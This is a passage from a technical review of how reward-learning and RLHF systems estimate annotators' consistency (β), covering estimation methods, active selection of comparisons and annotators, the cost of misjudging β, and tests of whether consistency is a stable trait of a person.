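Two-stage estimation is safer than joint estimation early in a project. The reward model is at its worst then, and an active learner tends to choose close pairs, so a joint fit adds the least information about an annotator's consistency β and the most error. Two-stage estimation fits β on gold questions alone, so the reward model's mistakes can't affect it, and the population prior keeps β finite for annotators with perfect scores. The remaining risk is that people treat gold questions differently from real work, which a joint fit would partly correct.

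A compromise is to estimate β from the gold questions, repeats and shared comparisons together, leaving out the reward model and giving every pair its own free gap. This uses more answers than two-stage estimation and is just as robust to a poor reward model. It needs several answers for each pair, since a single answer to a pair with a free gap gives no information about β.

Once the reward model predicts new answers well, the analyst can fit the reward and β jointly and compare the resulting β with the gold-only estimate. If the joint estimate is much lower, the likely causes are a poor reward model or gold questions that are easier than the real work. The analyst should keep the gold-only estimate until repeated questions show which cause is responsible.

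### With a neural reward model

Training a neural network to convergence for every update of β would take too much computation, but updating β takes little. It is more practical to train the network for one round with β fixed, update each annotator's β and the panel's λ from the network's predicted gaps, and use the new values in the next round.

The answers used to update β should not be the ones that trained the network. A large network can memorise answers, including mistakes, so the annotator seems to agree with it more often than they would on new pairs. For the annotator with β = 1 and gaps of 2, a network that has memorised half the answers, and still predicts gaps of 2, would raise the estimate of β to about 1.4. To avoid this, the analyst can train five networks, each on a different four-fifths of the pairs, and use each to predict the gaps of the pairs it hasn't seen. All the answers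 to a pair should stay in the same fifth, because otherwise a network may have trained on an earlier answer to a pair whose gap it is used to predict. The spread of the β estimates across the networks also gives a rough idea of how much the estimate depends on the reward model.

Hosseini and colleagues instead update the network and the trust values at every training step. Two of their safeguards matter for anyone who does this. The first is the zero start described earlier, which doesn't have to be exact. In simulations with a reliable majority, at least 92 percent of runs kept the correct direction when the typical starting gap was no more than 0.5. The second is to use separate losses, so that the reward loss treats the trust values as constants and the trust loss treats the reward as a constant.

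A third, more debatable safeguard multiplies each answer's loss by a weight proportional to the size of the annotator's trust, on top of the trust already in the formula. In the walking task with two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator, this raised the score from a plateau of 550 to about 950, because the network stopped learning from the random answers. But the best weight for an answer to a close comparison is proportional to β, and this scheme makes it roughly proportional to β². An annotator with half of another's β would get about a quarter of the weight instead of half. The extra weighting therefore helps when some annotators click at random, but it gives too little weight to answers from annotators who are only less consistent.

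## How uncertainty about the annotator changes the choice of comparisons

After fitting, a learner has a range of plausible values for each annotator's β, but most active learners ignore that range when they choose the next comparison. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a neural reward model and chooses the comparison with the highest expected information gain about those weights. Its choice model treats β as a single temperature setting, so uncertainty about the annotator does not affect the expected information gain.

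### Three scores for a question

Let y be the answer to a candidate question, and let I(y; z) be the expected information gain about z from seeing y. There are three ways to score the question, which differ in how they treat β.

| Score | Definition | Assumption about β |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-β gain | I(y; reward), with β set to a guess | The guess is exactly right |
| Averaged gain | I(y; reward), with β averaged out | β is uncertain and matters only through the reward |
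| Joint gain | I(y; reward, β) | β is uncertain and worth learning for its own sake |

An identity connects the last two:

I(y; reward, β) = I(y; reward) + I(y; β given reward).

The joint gain is the averaged gain plus whatever the answer would reveal about β to someone who already knew the reward.

Suppose the learner has two equally likely reward hypotheses. The gap between two options is +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, so this is an undecided pair. A second pair, the anchor, has a gap of +1 under both. The annotator never lapses and has a β of either 0.5 or 3, with equal probability. The annotator therefore picks the better option 62 or 95 percent of the time, depending on β, or 79 percent on average. The table shows the calculation in bits.

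| | Undecided pair | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| Uncertainty left if the reward were known | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Uncertainty left if the reward and β were known | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| **Averaged gain** (first row minus second) | 0.254 | 0 |
| **Joint gain** (first row minus third) | 0.384 | 0.130 |
| **Fixed-β gain**, with β at its mean of 1.75 | 0.395 | 0 |

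Fixing β at its mean overstates the value of the undecided pair by more than 50 percent, because it implies an annotator accuracy of 85 percent when the average over the two possible annotators is 79 percent.

A greedy learner, which always asks the question with the highest score, never asks the anchor question. Both reward hypotheses predict the same answer to it, so its fixed-β gain and averaged gain are both zero. Switching to the joint gain doesn't help, because the undecided pair still scores higher. It provides 0.254 bits about the reward and, given the reward, another 0.130 bits about β.

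Yet knowing β would make the undecided pair more valuable. It would be worth 0.725 bits if β were 3 and 0.044 bits if β were 0.5, or 0.384 on average instead of 0.254. (This equals the joint gain because one answer to an undecided pair reveals nothing about β on its own.)

### Calculating the scores from samples

With a neural reward model, a learner has to estimate these scores from samples. Zhou and Biyik draw a set of reward models from their distribution and calculate the probability each one assigns to the answer. The gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual probabilities.

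If a programmer includes uncertainty about β by drawing a value of β along with each reward model and leaving the formula unchanged, the result is the joint gain about the reward and β. In the example this is 0.384 bits, which the programmer might mistake for information about the reward alone.

To get the averaged gain, the learner must first average the answer probability over the plausible values of β for each reward model, then calculate that model's entropy from the average. If a joint fit has linked β to the reward, the learner should use the values of β that are plausible given that reward model. Averaging over β adds little computation for comparisons, since each additional value requires only one more evaluation of the logistic curve and no rerun of the neural network.

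### Is the greedy learner wrong to skip the anchor?

With only two questions left, the learner is right to skip the anchor. Asking the anchor first raises the expected gain from the undecided pair from 0.254 to 0.271 bits, but asking the undecided pair twice yields 0.381 bits about the reward.

The repeat is also a good test of the annotator. Someone with β = 0.5 gives the same answer twice 53 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for someone with β = 3. Whether the answers match provides 0.138 bits about β, slightly more than the anchor's 0.130. These figures assume that the annotator has forgotten the first answer, and the usual difficulty with repeats is that they may remember it.

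The anchor isn't worth including in a longer run of this kind either. Suppose the same annotator answers T unrelated undecided pairs. Together, the answers provide 0.384T bits about the gaps, minus a deduction for not knowing β. The deduction can't exceed 1 bit over the whole run, because the total uncertainty about β is 1 bit. Replacing one pair with an anchor reduces the deduction by 0.130 bits but loses 0.384 bits, a net loss of 0.254 bits for any T.

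This total includes information about links between pairs, such as "if the annotator was right about the first pair, they were probably right about the second". A learner that treats each pair separately can't use those links, so it gets only 0.254 bits per pair until something else reveals β. But knowing β would not change which option it picks, because it would follow the annotator's answer either way.

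Calibration questions are worth asking when β affects a decision. Suppose the regular annotator is known to have β = 1.5, while a newcomer is equally likely to have β = 0.5 or β = 3. The learner can send each undecided pair to either person.

| Gain from asking about an undecided pair | Regular annotator | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-β gain | 0.315 | 0.395 |
| Averaged gain | 0.315 | 0.254 |
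| Joint gain | 0.315 | 0.384 |

With the fixed-β gain, the learner sends every pair to the newcomer because it overestimates how informative their answers are. With the averaged gain, it sends every pair to the regular annotator, although there is an even chance that the newcomer is more than twice as informative. With the joint gain, it keeps choosing the newcomer to learn their β but never learns it, because single answers to unrelated undecided pairs don't reveal β.

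Five anchors with a gap of 1 improve on all three. The learner should switch to the newcomer only if they get all five right, which happens 78 percent of the time if β is 3 and 9 percent if β is 0.5. This rule raises the expected accuracy on later pairs from 81.8 to 86.1 percent. The anchors use up five questions, leaving the learner to guess on five pairs, so they improve overall accuracy only when there are more than about 40 pairs to judge.

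### Four ways to make room for calibration

| Remedy | When it pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reserved quota of calibration questions | Long jobs, or annotators who may get worse | Asks the same number whether or not β affects a decision |
| Calibration first | β decides whom to keep or what kind of question to ask | Misses later changes |
| Looking several steps ahead | Small problems in which questions differ in cost | Needs heavy computation, and a shallow search misses the anchors |
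| A design criterion that treats β as a nuisance parameter | Batches planned in advance, with the reward needed in fixed units | Relies on a good guess at β and the gaps |

A quota is the sensible default because it doesn't depend on any of the scores. The square-root rule gives about 15 calibration questions out of 100, spread over the whole job. The designer can shrink the quota if there is only one annotator and only the ranking of the options matters, because β then has little effect on any decision.

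Calibrating annotators first suits the newcomer example, where every pair judged by the wrong person is wasted. It also suits systems that must choose between comparisons and other kinds of feedback. It still needs a few later checks to catch annotators who become careless.

A lookahead rule scores a question by the value of the questions that will follow it, and it can help even when β is known. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reducing the error in predicting preferences to 10 percent took 958 queries with random selection, 563 with greedy selection by mutual information, and 413 with a lookahead rule. Adding noise to the simulated answers raised all the query counts but increased the relative advantage of active selection. The lookahead rule was used to learn the reward faster, so the result is only indirect evidence about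 calibration.

Planning only two or three questions ahead would not solve the newcomer problem. One correct answer to an anchor raises the newcomer's expected accuracy from 79 to 82 percent, barely above the regular annotator's. A single anchor would therefore need about 90 later pairs to make up for the question it uses, while a block of five needs about 40. With so short a lookahead, the learner would estimate almost no benefit from the first anchor and never get to the fifth.

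### Treating β as a nuisance parameter

A nuisance parameter affects the data but is not itself of interest. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) states the aim of designing experiments with such a parameter as finding observations that are informative mainly about the parameter of interest, whatever the value of the nuisance parameter. The averaged gain expresses this aim, with β as the nuisance parameter.

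The best design can depend on which parameters the experiment is meant to estimate. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives an example in which the experimenter sets a dial between 0 and 1. The best setting is 1 for learning about the parameter of interest and one half for learning about all the parameters together. Averaging out nuisance parameters can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and *Small-noise approximation for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty* (2021) offers an approximation for experiments with little noise. Human comparisons are very noisy, so this approximation is unlikely to suit them. But an annotator has only one or two noise parameters, so direct averaging is computationally feasible.

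Fisher information offers a cheaper criterion. Divide the information matrix into a block for the reward (I_rr), a block for the noise parameters (I_ββ) and the blocks that connect them (I_rβ and I_βr). The information about the reward that remains when β is unknown is

S = I_rr − I_rβ I_ββ⁻¹ I_βr.

S is the Schur complement. Its subtracted term is the information lost because a change in β can affect the annotator's answers in much the same way as a change in the reward. A designer chooses the questions that make S as large as possible, for instance by maximising its determinant.

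For one target pair with gap Δ, which the annotator judges n_t times, and n_a anchors at the best difficulty, the inverse of S is the variance of the estimated gap:

variance of Δ ≈ 1/(n_t β²p(1 − p)) + Δ²/(0.44 n_a).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second comes from not knowing β. With no anchors, the second term is infinite, which is the identifiability problem again. The next table divides 100 questions between the pair and the anchors when β and Δ are both 1.

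| Anchors | Answers to the target pair | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Infinite |
| 5 | 95 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 85 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.41 |

With one target pair, the best number of anchors is 40. Maximising the determinant of the whole information matrix, which treats β as equally important, would give 50. With ten target pairs, the number of anchors that minimises the average variance drops to about 17, because all ten pairs share the same estimate of β.

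Anchors have value under this criterion because the gap must be known in fixed units. If there is one annotator and only the order or ratio of the gaps matters, the designer should use the scaled gaps as the parameters of interest, and the anchors then have no value. The matrix also depends on the current guesses at β and the gaps. The variance formula is a large-sample approximation that ignores the chance of a perfect score on a short test, so it is unreliable for an annotator who will answer only ten anchors.

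### Why a noisier annotator can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) showed that when the learner can choose who answers, it can learn more from a less consistent annotator than from the most consistent one. A perfectly consistent annotator always picks the better option, so their answers reveal which option is better but not by how much. An annotator who sometimes makes mistakes provides evidence about the size of the gap, because smaller gaps produce more mistakes.

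The next table gives the expected information gain from one answer in two situations. In the first, the learner is uncertain which option is better. In the second, the better option is known, but the gap could be 0.5 or 2.

| Annotator's β | Gap is +1 or −1 | Gap is 0.5 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 2 | 0.47 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 4 | 0.87 bits | 0.06 bits |
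| 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.003 bits |

More consistency always helps in finding the better option, but an annotator with β = 2 is the best of the five for measuring the gap, and one with β = 10 is nearly useless for it.

Barnett and colleagues turned this into a selection rule. For each pair, the learner calculates the expected error in its reward weights after one more answer from each available annotator, then asks the annotator for whom that error is lowest. They tested the rule in a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 annotators, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. Over 100 questions, repeated for 100 sets of true weights, the rule did better than always asking the most consistent annotator, choosing one at random or always using β = 1. It selected the most consistent annotators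 first and moved to noisier ones as the estimate of the weights became more certain.

The set-up favoured noisy annotators. Weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so reward gaps were often in the tens and an annotator with β = 4 would almost never make a mistake. In preference work, even careful people disagree with themselves on a fifth of pairs or more, so the most consistent person available will often be the best choice for both purposes.

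The rule also requires knowing each annotator's β, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, because an error rate alone determines only the gap multiplied by β. Lapses cause a similar problem, because a misclick is equally likely at any gap and so provides no evidence about the gap's size. Using a noisy annotator to measure gaps therefore makes calibration more important.

### Planning whom to ask and when

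Barnett and colleagues' rule accounts only for the next answer. Freedman and colleagues extended it to planning many steps ahead. At each step in their setting, the system either takes an action that earns a hidden reward or accepts a penalty to ask a "teacher" to compare two items. Their method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a belief about the reward and about what each action produces. It then searches through possible sequences of actions and answers, using random simulation to estimate the value of each branch.

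In their main test, the system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. It can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, to compare types of paper. The researchers ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the task. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the relevance of the papers most accurately. The simpler methods asked one professor at random intervals for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. These methods also found the best conference in most runs, but they asked more unhelpful questions.

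The researchers also tested a version that could decide when to ask but not whom, so it got a random professor each time. It usually failed to identify the best conference. They take this as evidence that modelling the differences between annotators matters, since standard RLHF systems don't choose who answers either.

There are two reasons to discount the size of these advantages. First, the simpler methods always asked the middle professor, and asking the best professor would have made a stronger baseline. The middle professor's β is 0.01, so when the gap between two types of paper is 8, they choose the better one only 52 percent of the time. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the middle professor can sometimes be more informative than the best one, because errors reveal the size of a gap, but with β = 0.01, estimating a gap to within one unit would take about 40,000 answers, and only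 1,000 steps were available. Second, the three professors differ far more than the members of most panels do.

Their second experiment simulated a vaccine trial, with the three COVID-19 tests mentioned earlier as the teachers. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory test $62, all scaled down to fit the simulation. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at random without testing anyone earned slightly more reward, probably because it avoided the testing costs, but it didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

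Neither test included uncertainty about β. Freedman and colleagues estimate it beforehand with the shared-pair formula and treat it as known while planning. They note that the planner could instead treat β as part of the uncertain state and ask calibration questions when they are worthwhile, but this would make the problem larger and harder to solve. The planner also chose only which person to ask, because the pairs were random. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead the system to ask some groups of people less often and miss their perspectives.

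### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both at once. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a fixed language model, and that each annotator has a separate β for each topic. At every step, their method picks the combination of conversation and annotator that most increases the determinant of the information matrix for the reward weights. Because one answer changes the matrix in only one direction, this is the same as maximising

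β²p(1 − p) × (the learner's current variance for that gap).

The first factor is how much information one answer provides about the gap. For a fixed gap Δ, this is highest when βΔ is about 2.4, the same scaled gap that makes an anchor most informative about β. If the estimated gap is 1, the ideal annotator has β = 2.4, and one with β = 5 provides only 38 percent as much information. This is why the most consistent annotator is not necessarily the most informative, which is their first theorem. If the estimated gap is 0.2, the ideal β is 12, so on most panels the most consistent annotator should answer.

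They simulated 20 annotators with β values between 0 and 2, five topics and 10,000 candidate pairs, from which each method chose 1,000.

| What the method chose actively | Error in the reward weights |
|---|---|
| Pair and annotator | 1.25 |
| Pair only | 1.48 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing the pair reduced the error more than choosing the annotator did. But the true weights have a length of only 1.12, so guessing zero for every weight would have given a smaller error than any of these methods. The errors rank the methods but do not show that any of them recovered the weights well.

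A test on real data from PRISM gave a different order. Liu and colleagues sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated β for each combination, and let each method choose 5,000 of the comparisons. They then used each learned reward to pick the best of two to four responses to a question, and measured how highly people had rated that response on a scale of 0 to 100. With questions selected in batches of 50, choosing both pair and annotator scored 69.7, choosing only the annotator 69.3, choosing neither 68.7 and choosing only the pair 68.4. The differences are about one point, but the choice of annotator mattered more than the choice of pair in this test.

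They set β to 1 on the first topic for all 14 groups to fix the scale. One such constraint would have been enough, since every group shares the same reward. Using 14 assumes the groups are equally consistent on that topic, and if they aren't, the fit distorts their β values on other topics. They fitted β first and then held it fixed, and the budget of 5,000 doesn't appear to include the answers used for that fit. They acknowledge that small errors in β can change which question is chosen when scores are close, and that more calibration data may then be needed.

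*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further and gives each question a separate β for each feature of the reward, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person. The robot sets these values before it asks, based on which features it assumes the person will consider. A value of zero removes that feature from the predicted choice. The method then picks the question with the highest mutual information. Because the β values describe assumed attention and are not measured from the person, the mutual information score is only as reliable as that assumption. If the person considers a feature whose β is zero, the robot will attribute that feature's effect to the other features.

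### What a wrong β costs

Overestimating β usually does more damage than underestimating it. We can compare the two errors on the undecided pair again by measuring how many bits the answer adds, on average, to the learner's belief in the true hypothesis.

| True β | Assumed β | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.70 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.28 bits |

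A learner learns more slowly if it underestimates how reliable a consistent annotator is. If it overestimates a noisy annotator, it treats every mistake as strong evidence and ends up worse off than if it had asked nothing.

Ghosal and colleagues proved general versions of this in 2022. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner assumes, and the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. If the person makes a mistake, the model's probability for that choice under the true reward shrinks at least exponentially with the assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

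Their experiments used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colours an agent crossed. They compared three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person halts the agent at a chosen moment. For each kind, they fitted β on 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known rewards. They then learned a new reward from five more answers and measured the regret, or how far the agent's result fell short of the best possible.

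When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and nearly matched the true β. When they were more consistent than a β of 1 implies, the regret hardly changed, although the estimated reward values were less accurate. For comparisons, the researchers report a mean error of 0.06 in the fitted β. Twenty comparisons can't measure β to better than about 34 percent, even at the best difficulty, so the 0.06 probably reflects small true values of β or a squared error.

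Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. When simulated people undervalued later rewards and focused on the most intense moments, regret from demonstrations fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with a fitted one. A learner that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting β didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next, because no value of β reproduces that mistake well.

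#### Selection or interpretation

Ghosal and colleagues then let the learner choose which kind of feedback to request. The learner used β both to choose the question and to interpret the answer, and for each use they gave it either the true β or the default. Which use mattered more depended on whether the default was too high or too low.

| Situation | Where the correct β mattered most |
|---|---|
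| Comparisons very consistent (β = 10), demonstrations very noisy (β = 0.1), default of 1 | Choosing the question |
| Demonstrations the most consistent (β = 1), default of 10 | Interpreting the answer |
| Comparisons the most consistent, default too high for every kind of feedback | Both |

In the first situation, the learner has to know that comparisons are the better source. Once it asks for them, the default underestimates their β, which does little harm. In the second, the learner mostly asks for demonstrations anyway but trusts them far too much. The advice to err on the low side about β therefore holds for interpreting answers, but an underestimate can make the learner avoid its best source when it chooses questions.

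They also found that the best kind of feedback depends on β even when β is the same for all kinds. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from consistent people, and comparisons were the most informative from noisy people. A noisy person giving a demonstration can choose from many uninformative options, whereas a comparison restricts them to two options that the learner selected.

#### The user study

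The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on the screen. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five, for 35 trials in total. The demonstrations were difficult because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if the participant didn't press a key. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour, so they could work out the scores.

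As described earlier, fitting β helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02) and active selection (p = 0.0001), but there was no clear evidence that it helped with comparisons alone (p = 0.34). The 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not fully independent and these p-values probably overstate the evidence. The study supports calibration when a system has to choose between an easy and a hard way of giving feedback. It provides little evidence about choosing between comparisons, because the participants made few mistakes on any of them.

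#### Robustness to errors in β

Liu and colleagues report more reassuringly that, in a simulation, the quality of the final policy remained stable when they chose pairs and annotators using inaccurate β values. They drew the true values between 0 and 2, then added a random error of up to 1, 2 or 3. With errors of up to 3, the correlation between the true and assumed values would be only about 0.55, so this is a severe test of the selection method.

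This result doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, because the two studies tested different errors. Liu and colleagues put errors only into the selection step, so the learner still interpreted every answer correctly. They also tested only overestimates, so their results don't cover a learner that underrates its best annotator. In their simulations, choosing the right pair mattered more than choosing the right annotator, so a learner that didn't know who was reliable would still have kept most of the benefit. Errors in β might do more harm on the PRISM data, where the choice of annotator mattered more.

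A learner that averages over β is suitably cautious without deliberately underestimating β. In the worked example, where β is 0.5 or 3, the averaged prediction for a gap of 1 matches that of a single annotator with β = 1.31, well below the mean of 1.75. For a gap of 2, the matching β is 0.93. The correction grows with the gap because a mistake on a clear pair is strong evidence that the annotator is the noisy one, and the learner should then attribute the mistake to the annotator before it changes its estimate of the reward.

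## Testing whether a fitted consistency parameter can be trusted

A model with one β per person, such as the one Shejole and colleagues fit to crowdworkers, gives every annotator a value, even if no single number describes that person. The value is misleading if consistency changes with the topic, if people overlook what matters in some questions, or if an annotator wants something different from the rest of the panel.

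### Is consistency a property of the person?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which studied near-repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, also tests whether an annotator's background predicts how inconsistent they are. It uses PluriHarms ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale of 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, and the paper keeps a theme label only when all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, it divides the variance of the ratings by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made little or no difference to how much the person's ratings varied, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

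They then tried to predict 2,216 of these ratios, from 97 annotators, using race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures. No characteristic was significant at the 5 percent level. The largest coefficient, for women, was 0.044, against a baseline ratio of 0.87. Differences between annotators made up 11 percent of the variance that these characteristics left unexplained, differences between themes 51 percent, and everything else 37 percent. The researchers report the same pattern in PRISM and conclude that inconsistency is not a stable, predictable individual trait.

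A learner can measure β from someone's answers instead of predicting it from their age or politics. For this to work, β measured on some questions must carry over to others, and the study's variances allow a rough test. Themes that make everyone look inconsistent cancel out when the annotators all rate the same themes. Annotators account for 24 percent of the remaining variance, so one person's ratios on two different themes would correlate at only about 0.24. But each annotator had about 23 themes, and an average over 23 themes would correlate at about 0.88 with the same person's average over 23 others. Measuring β therefore works if the questions cover the whole job, but β measured on one topic is a poor guide to β on another.

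The ratio is also a poor stand-in for β, because dividing by a person's overall variance removes much of the difference between a careful rater and an erratic one. Suppose the variance of the prompts' true severity within a theme is 80 percent of the variance across the whole dataset. A rater with no noise has a ratio of 0.80, and a rater whose random noise doubles the overall variance of their ratings has a ratio of only 0.90. The standard deviation of the ratio among the study's annotators was 0.09, close to that difference, so large differences in noise could lie behind small differences in ratio. The researchers also found no separate cluster of bad annotators, which favours a continuous measure such as β over a pass mark.

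The sixfold range of slopes that Xing found in perceptual judgements is better evidence that people differ reliably. Each of the 25 participants made about 1,270 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. This gives each slope a standard error of roughly 7 percent, which is too small for chance to explain the range. But the participants did only one narrow task, so the data don't show whether they would rank in the same order on another.

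There is some evidence that consistency changes with the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of PluriHarms prompts, each pair making the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 5 percent of annotators on a pair about Goldman Sachs, 22 percent on one about security research and 24 percent on one about nuclear reactors. Part of the contrast is an artefact, because the Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6 out of 100, which left little room for an annotator's two ratings to differ. On the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so some of the apparent noise was a group-wide shift caused by the wording.

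### Questions that people do not attend to

In Xing's model, each question has its own β, which measures how much attention the question gets. Annotators may split over two chatbot answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a wrong drug dose that few people check. Xing calls the first case hard because close and the second hard because hidden.

Suppose 52 percent of annotators prefer answer i to another answer. A reward gap of 0.08 with a consistency parameter of β = 1 fits this, and so does a gap of 4 with β = 0.02. The preferences depend only on the product of the gap and β, so collecting more of them, including repeats, can't distinguish the two explanations. A standard reward model scores the two answers as almost equally good, which is wrong if one of them has a hidden flaw.

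Attention that varies between questions can also put the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one of the noise levels Xing considers, 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. Fitting a single β to equal numbers of answers on each pair gives rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit ranks B first because B won its easy comparison by a wide margin.

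A loop of comparisons can expose this problem. If one reward and one β explain the answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing ran a version of this test on 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A single score per model could not explain about 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The misfit worsened predictions by only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and it could also come from pooling different voters and prompts. A constant β is therefore a tolerable approximation for these averages, but averages over many prompts can hide a few badly misjudged questions.

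The answers alone can't separate a tie from a question the annotators didn't attend to, but response times can help. In the perceptual data, people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. A response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits from a single choice. That is still very little per answer, so the analyst needs average times over many people. Text length also affects response times, since longer texts take longer to read whatever their quality. A more direct test is to show the pair to new annotators and either give them more time or tell them what to check. A tie is more likely if the split stays near 50 percent, but if it moves to 85 percent, the original annotators had missed something.

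*Asking Smarter Questions* puts the second idea into practice. Its robot tells the user which features it is unsure about, such as distance from a person, and asks them to focus on those. Only those features then get a β above zero. In a study with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee mug, telling participants what to focus on improved the reward learned from ten comparisons and reduced their workload.

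The study supports the claim that attention changes answers, but nobody fitted the β values to the participants. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, which suggests that the other features still mattered. When simulated people ignored every feature the robot had not named, learning often stalled or got worse after a fast start, because the answers no longer showed how to balance one feature against another. A designer can check whether people ignore a feature by asking them to compare pairs that differ only in that feature. If its β is zero, the answers should split evenly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β for each comparison from the expected reliability of the feedback, and that expectation needs the same kind of check.

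### Annotators with different values

Unusual preferences can be mistaken for noise, as they can with gold questions that reflect the designer's values. Suppose an annotator with β = 2 shares the panel's preferences except on medical questions, which make up 15 percent of his work and on which he always prefers the opposite. If his comparisons have reward gaps of 1, 2 and 4 in equal numbers, he picks the option the panel's reward favours 82 percent of the time. Fitting his β with the panel's reward gives 0.6 instead of 2.

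Repeated questions show the difference here too. Although he often disagrees with the group, he gives the same answer twice on 92 percent of pairs, while an annotator whose β really is 0.6 would do so on 68 percent.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula for a single question. They take the rate at which two different people disagree and subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference is half of τ, which they call persistent disagreement. τ is the variance between people in how strongly they lean towards one option, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table applies the formula to three invented panels.

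| Panel judging one pair | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Half prefer i and half prefer j, each 88% of the time | 50.0% | 21.0% | 29.0 points |
| Everyone prefers i by a gap of 1, but half have β = 4 and half have β = 0 | 38.4% | 26.8% | 11.6 points |

The last row shows a weakness of this measure for estimating noise. Everyone on that panel has the same values, yet the difference is well above zero because some people are more consistent than others. Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping separate preferences when τ exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.15 in their simulations. Here τ is 0.23, so their rule would wrongly treat the panel as disagreeing about values. They do caution that persistent disagreement need not reflect meaningful differences in values. The analyst should also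 look at which options people choose when they repeat themselves. People who repeat their choice split evenly between i and j in the second panel, but 83 percent of them choose i in the third.

Forced choices also hide people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an even split could come from a panel of guessers, a panel divided into two firm camps, or a panel that would have declined to choose. To tell the three cases apart, the analyst needs both repeats, which identify the camps, and a "can't say" option, which identifies the abstainers. They tested this only on data simulated from their own model, with 512 forced choices per question. For one question with τ and the abstention rate each 0.1 away from the threshold, their formal guarantee needs about 15,000 repeated pairs to reach 95 percent confidence. An analyst can still estimate τ for a whole topic, because the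 difference in the table can be averaged over many questions without distortion, provided both disagreement rates come from the same questions.

When some groups have different values, a model that allows only one right answer misjudges everyone's reliability. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators labelling 500 items, with 80 percent of the annotators in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Each annotator either gave their group's answer or answered at random, so "competence" here is one minus the lapse rate. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.58 for an earlier model with one right answer per item and 0.81 for their model, NUTMEG, which allows one right answer per group. The correlations were similar for the majority and the minority. However, NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input, and the simulated annotators behaved as the model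 assumes.

#### What down-weighting does

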